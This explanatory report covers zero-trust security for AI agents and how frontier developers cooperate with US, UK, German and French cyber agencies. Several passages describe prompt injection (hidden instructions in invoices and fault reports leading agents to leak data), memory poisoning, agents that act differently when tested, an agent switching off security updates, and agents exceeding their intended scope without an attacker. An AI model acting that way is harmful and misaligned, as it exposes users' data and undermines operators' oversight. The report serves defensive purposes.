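# How frontier AI developers and national cybersecurity agencies work together on zero trust and agent security

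## What is zero trust, and which government bodies deal with AI agents?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which no person, device or program gets access to anything merely because it is on the right network. Before granting any request, the system checks who or what is making it, in what circumstances, and whether the organisation's policy allows it. Engineers developed the approach for offices, staff and laptops. It is now also used for AI agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them use tools and take actions towards a goal with limited supervision.

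Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. They have to keep their agents from exceeding their permissions. Government cybersecurity agencies want this too, and they also have to help power companies, hospitals and banks withstand attacks by agents.

### The trusted network and why it fails

The older security model puts defences at the network's edge. A firewall, which filters traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, keeps strangers out, but anyone logged in to the network can reach a broad range of files and servers. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard critique of this model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper, which has a co-author from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency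 (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defence.

The edge of the network has become hard to find because staff work from home, branch offices run their own networks, and cloud companies hold much of the data. But even if everyone came back to the office, the firewall would do little to detect or stop an attacker who had stolen a clerk's password and was already behind it. The attacker could go from the clerk's machine to the payroll server and from there to the backups. Engineers call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges that US federal agencies have faced.

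The idea of zero trust is older than the term. The US Defense Department worked on a design, "black core", that secured individual transactions instead of the network perimeter. In 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

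Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. An organisation that takes this seriously assumes that an attacker is present, and it trusts its own office network no more than the wireless network of a café. It follows seven tenets, which in plain words run like this:

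1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it starts.
3. Permission covers one resource for one session, with the least access that the task needs. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another.
4. Policy is dynamic. It takes in the identity of the requester, the state of the device and, where useful, behaviour, time and place.
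5. The organisation monitors the condition of every device it owns or works with, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Checks of identity and permission come before access, and they can recur while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues present these tenets as an ideal. They expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence, and they say that replacing technology wholesale will not by itself move an organisation to zero trust. The tenets apply only to the organisation's own people and partners, because a company cannot impose its internal policy on anonymous visitors to its website.

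### How a request reaches a resource

If an engineer at a water utility wants to open the maintenance database from a laptop, under zero trust the laptop can't connect to it directly. The request first goes to a **policy enforcement point**, a gate in front of the database. This may be a single portal or two parts, one on the laptop and one at the database.

The gate forwards the request to the **policy decision point**, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine decides whether to grant access and logs the result. It bases the decision on the utility's own rules and on information from other systems, such as whether the laptop runs up-to-date software, whether it has known flaws, whether the request comes at an odd hour, and whether there are reports of attacks under way. The policy administrator then carries out the decision. If the engine grants access,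 the administrator issues a credential for this one session and configures the gate to open the connection. Otherwise, it signals the gate to shut the connection. These signals travel on a separate channel from the data itself.

The gate monitors the connection while it is open. If the laptop's condition changes during that time, the engine can revoke its approval, and the gate then ends the session.

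Rose and colleagues compare the gate to an airport security checkpoint. Beyond the checkpoint, passengers and crew move around the terminal, and everyone presumes that everyone else is safe. The boarding area is an "implicit trust zone", where the checkpoint cannot control what people do. Zero trust shrinks this zone by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource, as if the airport checked people at the door of each aircraft.

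Some uncertainty remains however small the zone gets. A thief with valid credentials or an employee with bad intentions may pass every check, and *Zero Trust Architecture* lists both among the threats that remain under the design. The paper also uses the word "subject" for any requester, including applications and other non-human entities. The design could therefore already cover AI agents in 2020, though it is harder to say what giving an agent its own identity requires.

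### CISA's maturity model

CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) gives organisations a way to measure their progress towards zero trust, which the tenets do not. It divides the work into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three capabilities apply across all five pillars: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance.

Within each pillar, an organisation can be at one of four stages: "Traditional" (the starting point), "Initial", "Advanced" or "Optimal". CISA added "Initial" in the second version because organisations start from different places. According to SC Media's summary, *CISA updates zero trust maturity guidance*, progress on identity means using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and detecting risky identities in real time, while progress on devices means knowing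 what devices there are and checking them continuously.

The version of CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* in use is 2.0, from April 2023, which CISA's web page still listed in 2025. It predates most of the agents that developers now sell. CISA wrote it for federal agencies but recommends that everyone else review it too.

### The vocabulary of agents

Suppose the same water utility buys an **AI agent** to handle maintenance. The agent reads an email reporting a broken pump, looks up the pump's model in the database, files a work order and orders the part, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about the pump.

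**Least privilege** means giving a person, program or agent only the access that its task needs. This agent needs access to the maintenance inbox and the work-order system, but not to the payroll records. It should not be able to approve its own purchases.

**Prompt injection** is hiding instructions in material a model reads so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain white text on a white page telling the agent to forward the customer list. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies' guidance of October 2026 treats an action that results from prompt injection as *instructed*, since an adversary gave the instruction. The guidance reserves its main category, the "SI control incident", for cases in which the agent departed from its task without anyone instructing it to.

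A **sandbox** is an isolated computing environment for training or testing an agent. The developer of the maintenance agent might build a copy of the utility's mail system, fill it with invented customers, cut it off from the internet, and see what the agent does there.

The utility itself is **critical infrastructure**, like power, health care and finance, meaning that its failure would seriously harm a country. Its office computers hold email and bills, and a mistake there loses data. Its other computers open valves, run pumps and set the dose of chlorine. These are called **operational technology**, or OT, and a mistake in them can contaminate the water.

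Zero trust is harder to apply to operational technology (OT), since much of the equipment is old and a security control that interrupts a pump may cause the same disruption as an attack. In April 2026 CISA (2026) and four other US departments and agencies published a guide to the problem, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Their reasons included the growing connection of OT to other networks and the activity of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China and that CISA has observed targeting OT.

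### Why US documents now say "super intelligence"

Several of the American bodies changed their names in the autumn of 2026 because of Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. It directs federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". According to the order, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

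Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative* explains that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology as before. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, even a spam filter. Researchers use "super intelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses humans at every intellectual task, so a reader new to the subject could easily misread a federal document of October 2026 as a claim that such systems exist. Readers can replace "SI" with "AI" in these documents without changing the meaning.

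That may change. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence (SI) and assess whether it should change or replace the one for AI. In the meantime, statutes and older documents keep their wording. For example, the Federal Register still lists Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

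NIST acted quickly, and by 30 September its general web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. Its testing centre took its third name in under three years. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and ExecutiveGov also mentions a NIST SI Consortium, the group of outside organisations that advises NIST on measurement and testing. The Pentagon followed on 13 November, when its AI office changed its name but kept its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames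 CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

### Who does what

Most of the bodies that deal with agent security are cybersecurity agencies, which defend networks and help respond to attacks. A few are standards or testing bodies, which write technical guidance or measure what models can do. The two kinds have different powers, and most of these bodies have fewer powers than their names suggest.

| Body | Kind | Main work | Can it issue binding orders? |
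|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Cybersecurity agency | Defends civilian government networks; advises infrastructure operators | Yes, to federal civilian agencies |
| NSA, with its Super Intelligence Security Center (US) | Intelligence and cybersecurity agency | Protects military and intelligence systems; works with industry on AI security | Yes, to agencies that run national security systems |
| NIST, with CAISSI (US) | Standards body with a testing centre | Writes security guidance; tests frontier models | No, but the Commerce Secretary can make its standards binding on federal agencies |
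| National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (UK) | Cybersecurity agency | Publishes guidance; helps with serious incidents | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Testing body | Tests frontier models | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate, ASD | Intelligence and cybersecurity agency | Publishes guidance; responds to incidents | Not alone; with ministerial authority it can step in at critical infrastructure |
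| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Cybersecurity agency | Publishes guidance; responds to incidents | No |
| Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (Germany) | Cybersecurity agency, with standards and certification work | Supervises security in government and important companies | Yes, to companies under Germany's NIS2 law |
| ANSSI (France) | Cybersecurity agency | Protects state networks; inspects vital operators | The prime minister sets the rules for vital operators; ANSSI checks them |

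CISA's directives bind federal civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of Agriculture, but not OpenAI or a water utility. A 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA's director authority over networks that carry military and intelligence work. NIST has even less power, and the authority statement in its *Zero Trust Architecture* makes the document optional for organisations outside government. So none of these three bodies can simply order a frontier developer to change how it confines its agents. A developer that sells to the government may face some of the same requirements in its contracts, but only for the systems the government buys.

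Germany is the exception in the table. Since December 2025, its law under NIS2, the European Union's directive on the security of important sectors, has let the BSI give binding instructions to the companies it covers. Most of these companies operate services rather than develop AI models.

In the United States, different bodies receive different kinds of incident report. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance from October 2026 under which organisations send legally required cyber incident reports to CISA, and voluntary reports about agents that overstepped their limits to CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre. KVIA's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) reported that the centre would be part of the office through which the NSA already worked with private industry and foreign partners.

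Those partners often sign guidance together. MeriTalk reports that CISA, the FBI and the cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined the NSA's 2024 advice on deploying AI systems securely. The countries represented match the membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which does not include Germany or France.

CAISSI has the most direct contact with the developers' unreleased models, partly through its May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (ABC Color, *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA*, 2026). It is also small and unsettled. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a November 2026 Associated Press investigation carried by N+, puts its budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI hired a director in April and dismissed him within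 days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

It is also not entirely clear who directs the centre's work. Formally, it is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports the Associated Press's finding that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that a small centre might get more money and attention if it were closer to the president.

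## How does zero trust apply to an AI agent, and where does it fall short?

An AI agent can go through the same access checks as an engineer with a laptop, provided that the policy engine can identify which agent is making the request, whom it is acting for and what the request is for. Most of the standards needed for this already exist. But an agent that passes every check may still use its access in a way nobody wanted, and the checks cannot distinguish this from intended use.

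### One request from start to finish

In the water utility example, an engineer has asked the maintenance agent to replace the seal on a broken pump, and the agent now needs to file a work order.

Under zero trust, an AI agent first has to prove which agent it is. It does this with a cryptographic key that it shares with neither its user nor any other agent. The access system looks for the key in a register of approved agents and refuses the request if the key is missing. Six cybersecurity agencies recommend this arrangement in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Many organisations skip it because it is quicker to let the agent log in as its user. Two NIST identity specialists describe this habit in *Back to the Future*, a post on old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. If an agent uses an engineer's password, the log attributes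 all of its actions to the engineer, and the organisation cannot tell afterwards which of them placed a bad order.

The agent must also show on whose behalf it is acting, so the request carries the engineer's identity as well as the agent's own. OAuth 2.0, a standard often used for this, lets a person authorise one program to use an account elsewhere without giving it the password. The gate needs both identities because the agent may have wider rights than the person behind it. Suppose the agent may place orders of any size and an apprentice may place none. If the gate checks only the agent's permissions, the apprentice can buy anything by asking the agent. Security engineers call an agent in this position a "confused deputy". To prevent this, the gate should allow only actions that both the agent and the person are permitted to take.

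If the request is approved, the policy administrator issues a credential that works only for the work-order system and expires when the job is done. The usual alternative is an API key, a string of characters that gives anyone who presents it access to a service. These keys often remain valid long after the job ends, and NIST's specialists say people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer methods tie the credential to the agent's private key, so a thief who copies only the credential usually cannot use it.

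The gate checks each tool call as it arrives. A tool call is the model's request to other software to look something up or change something. The agencies describe what could happen if the gate checked only once. In their example, a company's support agent gets broad access at start-up, and the system stores the approval. An attacker then takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, reaches customers' accounts through it, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle bills and refunds. Checking each call might have stopped the attack.

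Finally, something other than the agent has to record what happened, in a place where the agent cannot write. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records that also distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did.

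This is harder with several agents. If the maintenance agent hands the purchase to a second agent, which calls a third, somebody has to decide whose rights the later agents use. In a reply to a NIST request for comment, Anthropic (2026) called permissions across agents "a significant unsolved challenge". NIST's specialists point to work on specifications that would reduce the rights at each handover.

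### The joint guidance of May 2026

The NSA (2026) announced the agencies' guidance on 30 April 2026, and CISA announced it the next day. They wrote it with the cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry.

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent can reach the finance systems, the email and the contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gets all of that access and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did the work.
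- **Design and configuration.** The system was insecure from the start, as with the support agent whose approval nobody checked again.
- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a way its designers did not expect. An agent whose task is to keep a server running might switch off security updates, because updates require a restart.
- **Structure.** Agents depend on each other, so one agent's invented answer becomes the next one's fact.
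- **Accountability.** Several agents approve a payment together, it turns out to be wrong, and the records are too scattered to show which of them caused the mistake.

Zero trust is strongest against the first two, and its logs help with accountability. It helps much less against an agent that was authorized to switch off the updates.

The agencies' advice on identity and privilege goes further than the single request above. They advise organisations to forbid agents from changing their own privileges. When an agent delegates work, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call, and the system should automatically cut its permissions when it starts to behave oddly. The agencies also want organisations to split the work into roles, so that one agent reads and another acts.

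The agencies see AI agents as IT systems that belong under an organisation's existing security rules, and they don't want AI security to become a separate discipline. They name NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* among the frameworks to follow.

The agencies' most important advice is that, until standards and tests mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. One reason is that an agent may behave differently when it is being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. The agencies advise starting with small, well-defined tasks and widening the agent's access as experience accumulates, while keeping a way to withdraw it. They also suggest asking whether the organisation needs a repetitive task at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

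The guidance has two weaknesses. The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, yet they observe in their opening paragraph that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. A utility that already has an agent close to its pumps can't tell from this whether to remove it. The agencies also make more than a hundred recommendations and arrange them by stage of work, not importance. A small water company probably can't work through them all as a large bank could, so it needs to know which to do first.

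### Germany and France, and NIST's open questions

The German BSI and the French ANSSI had applied zero trust to language models nine months earlier. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported their joint paper on 12 August 2025, though it named France's data protection authority as the French author. ANSSI's page for *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) credits the paper to ANSSI and the BSI and highlights three recommendations: limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent, and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 includes all three, but it deals specifically with agents and gives detailed instructions on their identities and keys, whereas the Franco-German paper covers systems built on language models.

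The BSI's later advice on manipulated inputs recommends combining zero trust with filters and monitoring, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. The BSI acknowledges that these measures make an attack harder but do not guarantee immunity.

NIST has mostly asked questions so far. Its testing centre published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January, with replies due by 9 March. The request covered three kinds of risk: an attacker may manipulate the data a model learns from or reads, the model may contain a backdoor, or a model nobody has tampered with may do harm by pursuing the wrong objective. NIST listed least privilege and zero trust among the measures organisations already take, and asked whether some established practices might be unsuitable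 for agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), handles this adaptation. It builds example systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They list existing standards that might work, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. They also want to cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that many agents use to connect to tools.

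Much of their paper consists of questions. One of the hard ones is how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do. A manager can write down what a payroll clerk's job requires. But an agent is useful because it finds its own way to a goal, so a list of permissions written in advance will either stop it from working or give it more access than it needs. Booth and colleagues also ask about combined information. An engineer may be allowed to see each of ten documents but not the conclusion an agent draws from all ten.

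In May the agencies told organisations to give each agent the minimum access its task requires, while NIST was still asking how to determine that minimum. The advice is easy to follow for an agent with one narrow job, such as ordering pump seals, but vague for a general assistant, which is the kind of agent most developers want to sell.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of these comments and was still inviting more. The practice guide, which is to show working examples, had not yet appeared. The guide will at first cover only agents that a company runs inside its own systems, so it would apply to the water utility's maintenance agent but not to a stranger's agent that contacts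 the utility from outside.

### How much limits on access achieve

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why security engineers care so much about scope and expiry.

Suppose a programmer works for a firm that writes software for water utilities. She can open 200 code repositories, each of which stores the source code of one program. She lets a coding agent work under her own login, which stays valid for 90 days. The agent's reach is then

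200 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 432,000 repository-hours.

Now she gives the agent its own credential instead, for the one repository it has to work on, and for 15 minutes:

1 repository × 0.25 hours = 0.25 repository-hours.

The reach has shrunk by a factor of about 1.7 million, mostly because of the shorter time. If she had kept the 90 days and cut only the number of repositories, 2,160 repository-hours would remain, compared with 50 if she had kept all 200 repositories and cut only the time.

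The time limit on a credential and its restriction to one repository protect against different things. A short life makes the credential useless to a thief who finds it a week later. It does little against an agent that goes wrong in the middle of its task, because an agent works far faster than a person and can open many files in a quarter of an hour. In that case, the restriction limits the damage by keeping the agent out of other repositories.

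Things can still go wrong within the agent's limits. For example, the agent might be assigned to fix a fault in the billing program and read customers' fault reports to find out what is broken. If one report contains a hidden instruction to make the program send every customer's address to an outside server, the agent could follow it and save the changed code.

The gate allowed all of this because the right agent made the request, on behalf of a programmer who may edit the billing program, with a credential that was six minutes old. The agent changed the one repository it was allowed to change, and changing code was its task. Zero trust kept the attacker out of the other 199 repositories, which is an important protection. But it could not distinguish a good change from a bad one, because both pass the gate's checks.

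When the credential expires nine minutes later, the bad code remains, and it will run at every utility that installs the next version until someone notices. A figure like 0.25 repository-hours measures what the agent could touch and for how long, but not how bad the result may be, which depends on what is in the repository.

### Harm without an attacker

The same gap exists when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's reply to NIST gives three examples. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. She means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. An agent without email access discovers that it can send a message in a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information.

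None of these agents broke a rule that a gate could check. The calendar agent had permission to edit the calendar, and the agent was allowed to read every document that revealed the salaries. Anthropic argues that NIST's existing documents have no category for such cases, because they define an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority" or assume that a human is misusing the system. In March 2026, it asked NIST to develop a vocabulary for these cases. In October, the US agencies' practices introduced the term "SI control incident" for some of them.

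Anthropic is right about the gap, but its argument is also convenient for a company that sells agents, because if an agent did nothing wrong by the existing definitions, it is less obvious that its developer did. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes the difficulty from the customer's side in *Agent Security RFI*, its reply to NIST. Ordinary software follows written instructions, so a customer has to trust only that it carries them out correctly. Whoever deploys an agent also has to trust its judgment. Zero trust removes the need to trust the network, but not the need to trust the judgment of whoever has been given access. Companies have long had this problem with employees, and they deal with it through supervision, separation of duties and the threat of dismissal, of which only the first two work on an agent.

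### Why prompt injection may never go away

In December 2025, the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, made the strongest case against hoping for a complete fix. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cites press coverage of the warning.

The NCSC compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website field, such as one asking for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the website's own command separately from the visitor's input, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, although many people assume that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. A model receives its user's request, the email it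 is reading and any instruction hidden in that email as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. Nothing inside the model reliably distinguishes instructions from information. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, and that organisations should plan to limit the damage.

This argument is based on how current models work, so a different design could one day invalidate it. Developers also train models to resist hidden instructions, which reduces the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. Anthropic, which has an incentive to present its models as secure, similarly acknowledges that no model will ever be perfectly robust and that a security design that depends on the model behaving perfectly will eventually fail.

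The problem is worse for agents with memory. An agent may read a poisoned document, save a false statement from it as a useful fact, and act on it weeks later. By then, as Anthropic points out, the scan of the incoming document is long over and the action looks like normal reasoning. Credentials that expire after 15 minutes don't prevent this, because the false memory can last for months.

### Controls outside the model

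*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's survey of the replies to NIST, found that much of the industry thinks something other than the model must be the last line of defence. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint body, all asked for at least one layer of enforcement that sits outside the model, follows fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. Two research groups supported this view with attacks that had beaten the defences they targeted in more than 90% of attempts.

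Anthropic's version of zero trust has four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the software that runs it and records its actions, and the environment that confines it. Most security tests focus on the model. Anthropic argues that the other layers determine how much damage a failure does, and that customers should therefore ask how far the damage could spread if the model were compromised. A model that follows a hidden instruction can do a lot of harm if it has a store of passwords and an open internet connection, but little if it runs in a sealed sandbox.

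In the billing example, a rule at the network's edge could let the agent reach only the firm's own servers. The agent could then send nothing to a stranger, but the altered program could still do so later, on another company's computers. Fixed rules in general can refuse only what somebody thought of in advance. They also need upkeep, because an allowlist of tools may go out of date without any visible change. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does after a customer has approved it.

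The utility could also separate tasks between two agents, one that can only read incoming email and another that files orders and never sees an email. A hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice would then directly reach only the agent that cannot act on it. But if the reading agent writes a free-form summary for the ordering agent, the instruction may survive in the summary, and Anthropic warns that the ordering agent is likely to trust a message from another agent more than a raw email. It is safer to have the reading agent fill in a form with a pump number and a part number, and to have ordinary software reject anything else. This is less flexible, because the ordering agent would not receive a supplier's useful remark that the part has a new model number.

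None of this is well tested yet. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the developers themselves call the field "nascent" and say agents are hard to evaluate for vulnerabilities.

### How often should a human approve?

The remaining safeguard is human approval, which the agencies want before every high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Several agents would have to agree to an action of moderate importance, and a human would also have to agree to a serious one.

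Anthropic objects to requiring approval at every step. If a person has to confirm each action, they lose much of the time the agent saves. Worse, people get used to the prompts and stop reading them. Anthropic mentions sessions with hundreds of actions. In a hypothetical session with 300 prompts at ten seconds each, approvals would take 50 minutes, and the person probably would not read the last prompt as carefully as the first.

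NIST's specialists share Anthropic's worry about frequent approval requests, though unlike Anthropic they have no commercial interest in reducing interruptions. They compare the problem to an attack that already works on people, in which a thief who has stolen a password sends repeated login requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "allow" to make them stop. They see a further danger in agents that can ask their users questions, because such an agent can also ask for a password.

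The agencies' and Anthropic's positions are closer than they appear. The agencies don't call for human approval at every step, and Anthropic keeps approval of single actions as a backstop. They differ on who decides when the agent should ask. The agencies leave this to the people who design or operate the system, never to the agent. Anthropic relies partly on its model, Claude, which it trains to stop and ask when unsure. It reports that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as on the simplest ones.

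That figure shows that Claude asks more when the work is harder, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, it does not show that Claude asks at the right moments. The agencies have the stronger argument on prompt injection, because a model that has mistaken a hidden instruction for a real one may be confident in what it is doing and see no reason to ask. Claude's questions are useful for misunderstandings, like the one about the deleted emails, where a single question would have saved the mailbox.

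Approving a plan in advance may be a workable compromise. The agent proposes to read the pump's record, file one work order and buy one seal from a registered supplier, and the engineer approves the plan once. Anthropic's coding product has such a mode, and NIST's specialists mention approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic adds that a plan has to be short enough for people to read, which will be difficult for tasks that last days.

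A plan alone does not stop prompt injection, because the engineer approves it before the agent opens the poisoned invoice. The plan helps if the gate enforces it by blocking a second purchase or a purchase from an unknown supplier, even when the invoice has misled the agent. The agent could still order the wrong seal from the right supplier, but the utility can return a seal, whereas it can't reverse a wrong dose of chlorine.

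## Through which channels do developers and agencies cooperate?

Most cooperation between frontier developers and security agencies is voluntary. The two sides write guidance together, exchange reports of attacks and flaws, and test models before release. A June 2026 US executive order added a way for developers to show the government a model before giving it to selected partners. Some of these channels concern how a developer protects its own systems, which is where zero trust applies, but the ones that have received the most attention concern what a model can do.

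### Drafting guidance together

In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that contributed, and agencies from 18 countries, including Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, endorsed the guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding. They cover the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system, and recommend that developers take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers.

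Agencies need this help because few people outside the developers have run a frontier model. In return, the developers learn early what governments are likely to recommend and can argue against it. Outside readers usually can't tell from the finished text which recommendations a company proposed or softened.

In the United States, much of this work takes place at NIST. In February 2024, its testing centre opened a consortium with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data or tools for its measurement and testing work.

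NIST also invites written comments from anyone. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum submitted comments on agent security in early 2026. CAISI, as the testing centre was then called, also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is meant to make agents secure and able to work with one another. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre also sought comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. Developers are a small minority in these consultations, though a reply from a company that trains the models probably counts for more than most.

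### How an incident report moves through CISA

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a forum where the agency and private companies plan defences and share information about threats. CISA set it up in 2021 under a power Congress had granted earlier that year. In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems and what CISA may do with the reports.

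About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries shaped the playbook in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. According to CISA, Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the exercises. CISA also says that OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business took part in a 2024 exercise. Stability AI, which develops image generators, also worked with the JCDC.

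Suppose a developer discovers that hidden instructions in invoices have caused its agent to send customers' files to a stranger's server. The company writes a report on when the incident began, which product it affected, how staff noticed it and where the files went. It labels the report using the Traffic Light Protocol, a common system for marking how widely information may be shared. "Red" restricts a report to the people who receive it, and "clear" lets anyone publish it. The company then sends the report to CISA.

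CISA's analysts check the report and compare it with what others have told them. As far as the label allows, they may warn organisations probably reached by the same attacker, tell other JCDC members how to detect the attack, or publish an advisory. A water utility that uses the same agent could then block the attacker's server before a poisoned invoice arrives. The developer also benefits, because CISA may already know from another company who the attacker is.

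This works best when there is an attacker. If an agent oversteps its limits without one, there may be no address to block. Others could learn from how the developer had confined the agent and why that failed, but a company has more reason to keep those details to itself. In October 2026 the US agencies created a separate route for reporting such incidents to CAISSI and the NSA.

CISA promised in 2025 to update the playbook regularly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency has since lost more than a thousand employees, including AI security specialists.

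### The law that protects companies that share

A company that tells the government about an attack takes a legal risk, because its report may contain a customer's data and the customer may sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk by protecting companies that follow its rules from liability. The act lets the federal government collect and pass on threat information, and lets companies voluntarily share it with the government and each other, according to *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

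The law was still in force in mid-November 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress originally gave it ten years, and since the autumn of 2025 it has survived on short extensions:

- It lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down. The agreement that reopened the government extended it to the end of January 2026.
- It lapsed again for a few days. President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February 2026, which ran to 30 September and, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, applied retroactively from the original expiry date.
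- In September 2026 Congress extended it once more in a stopgap spending bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports.

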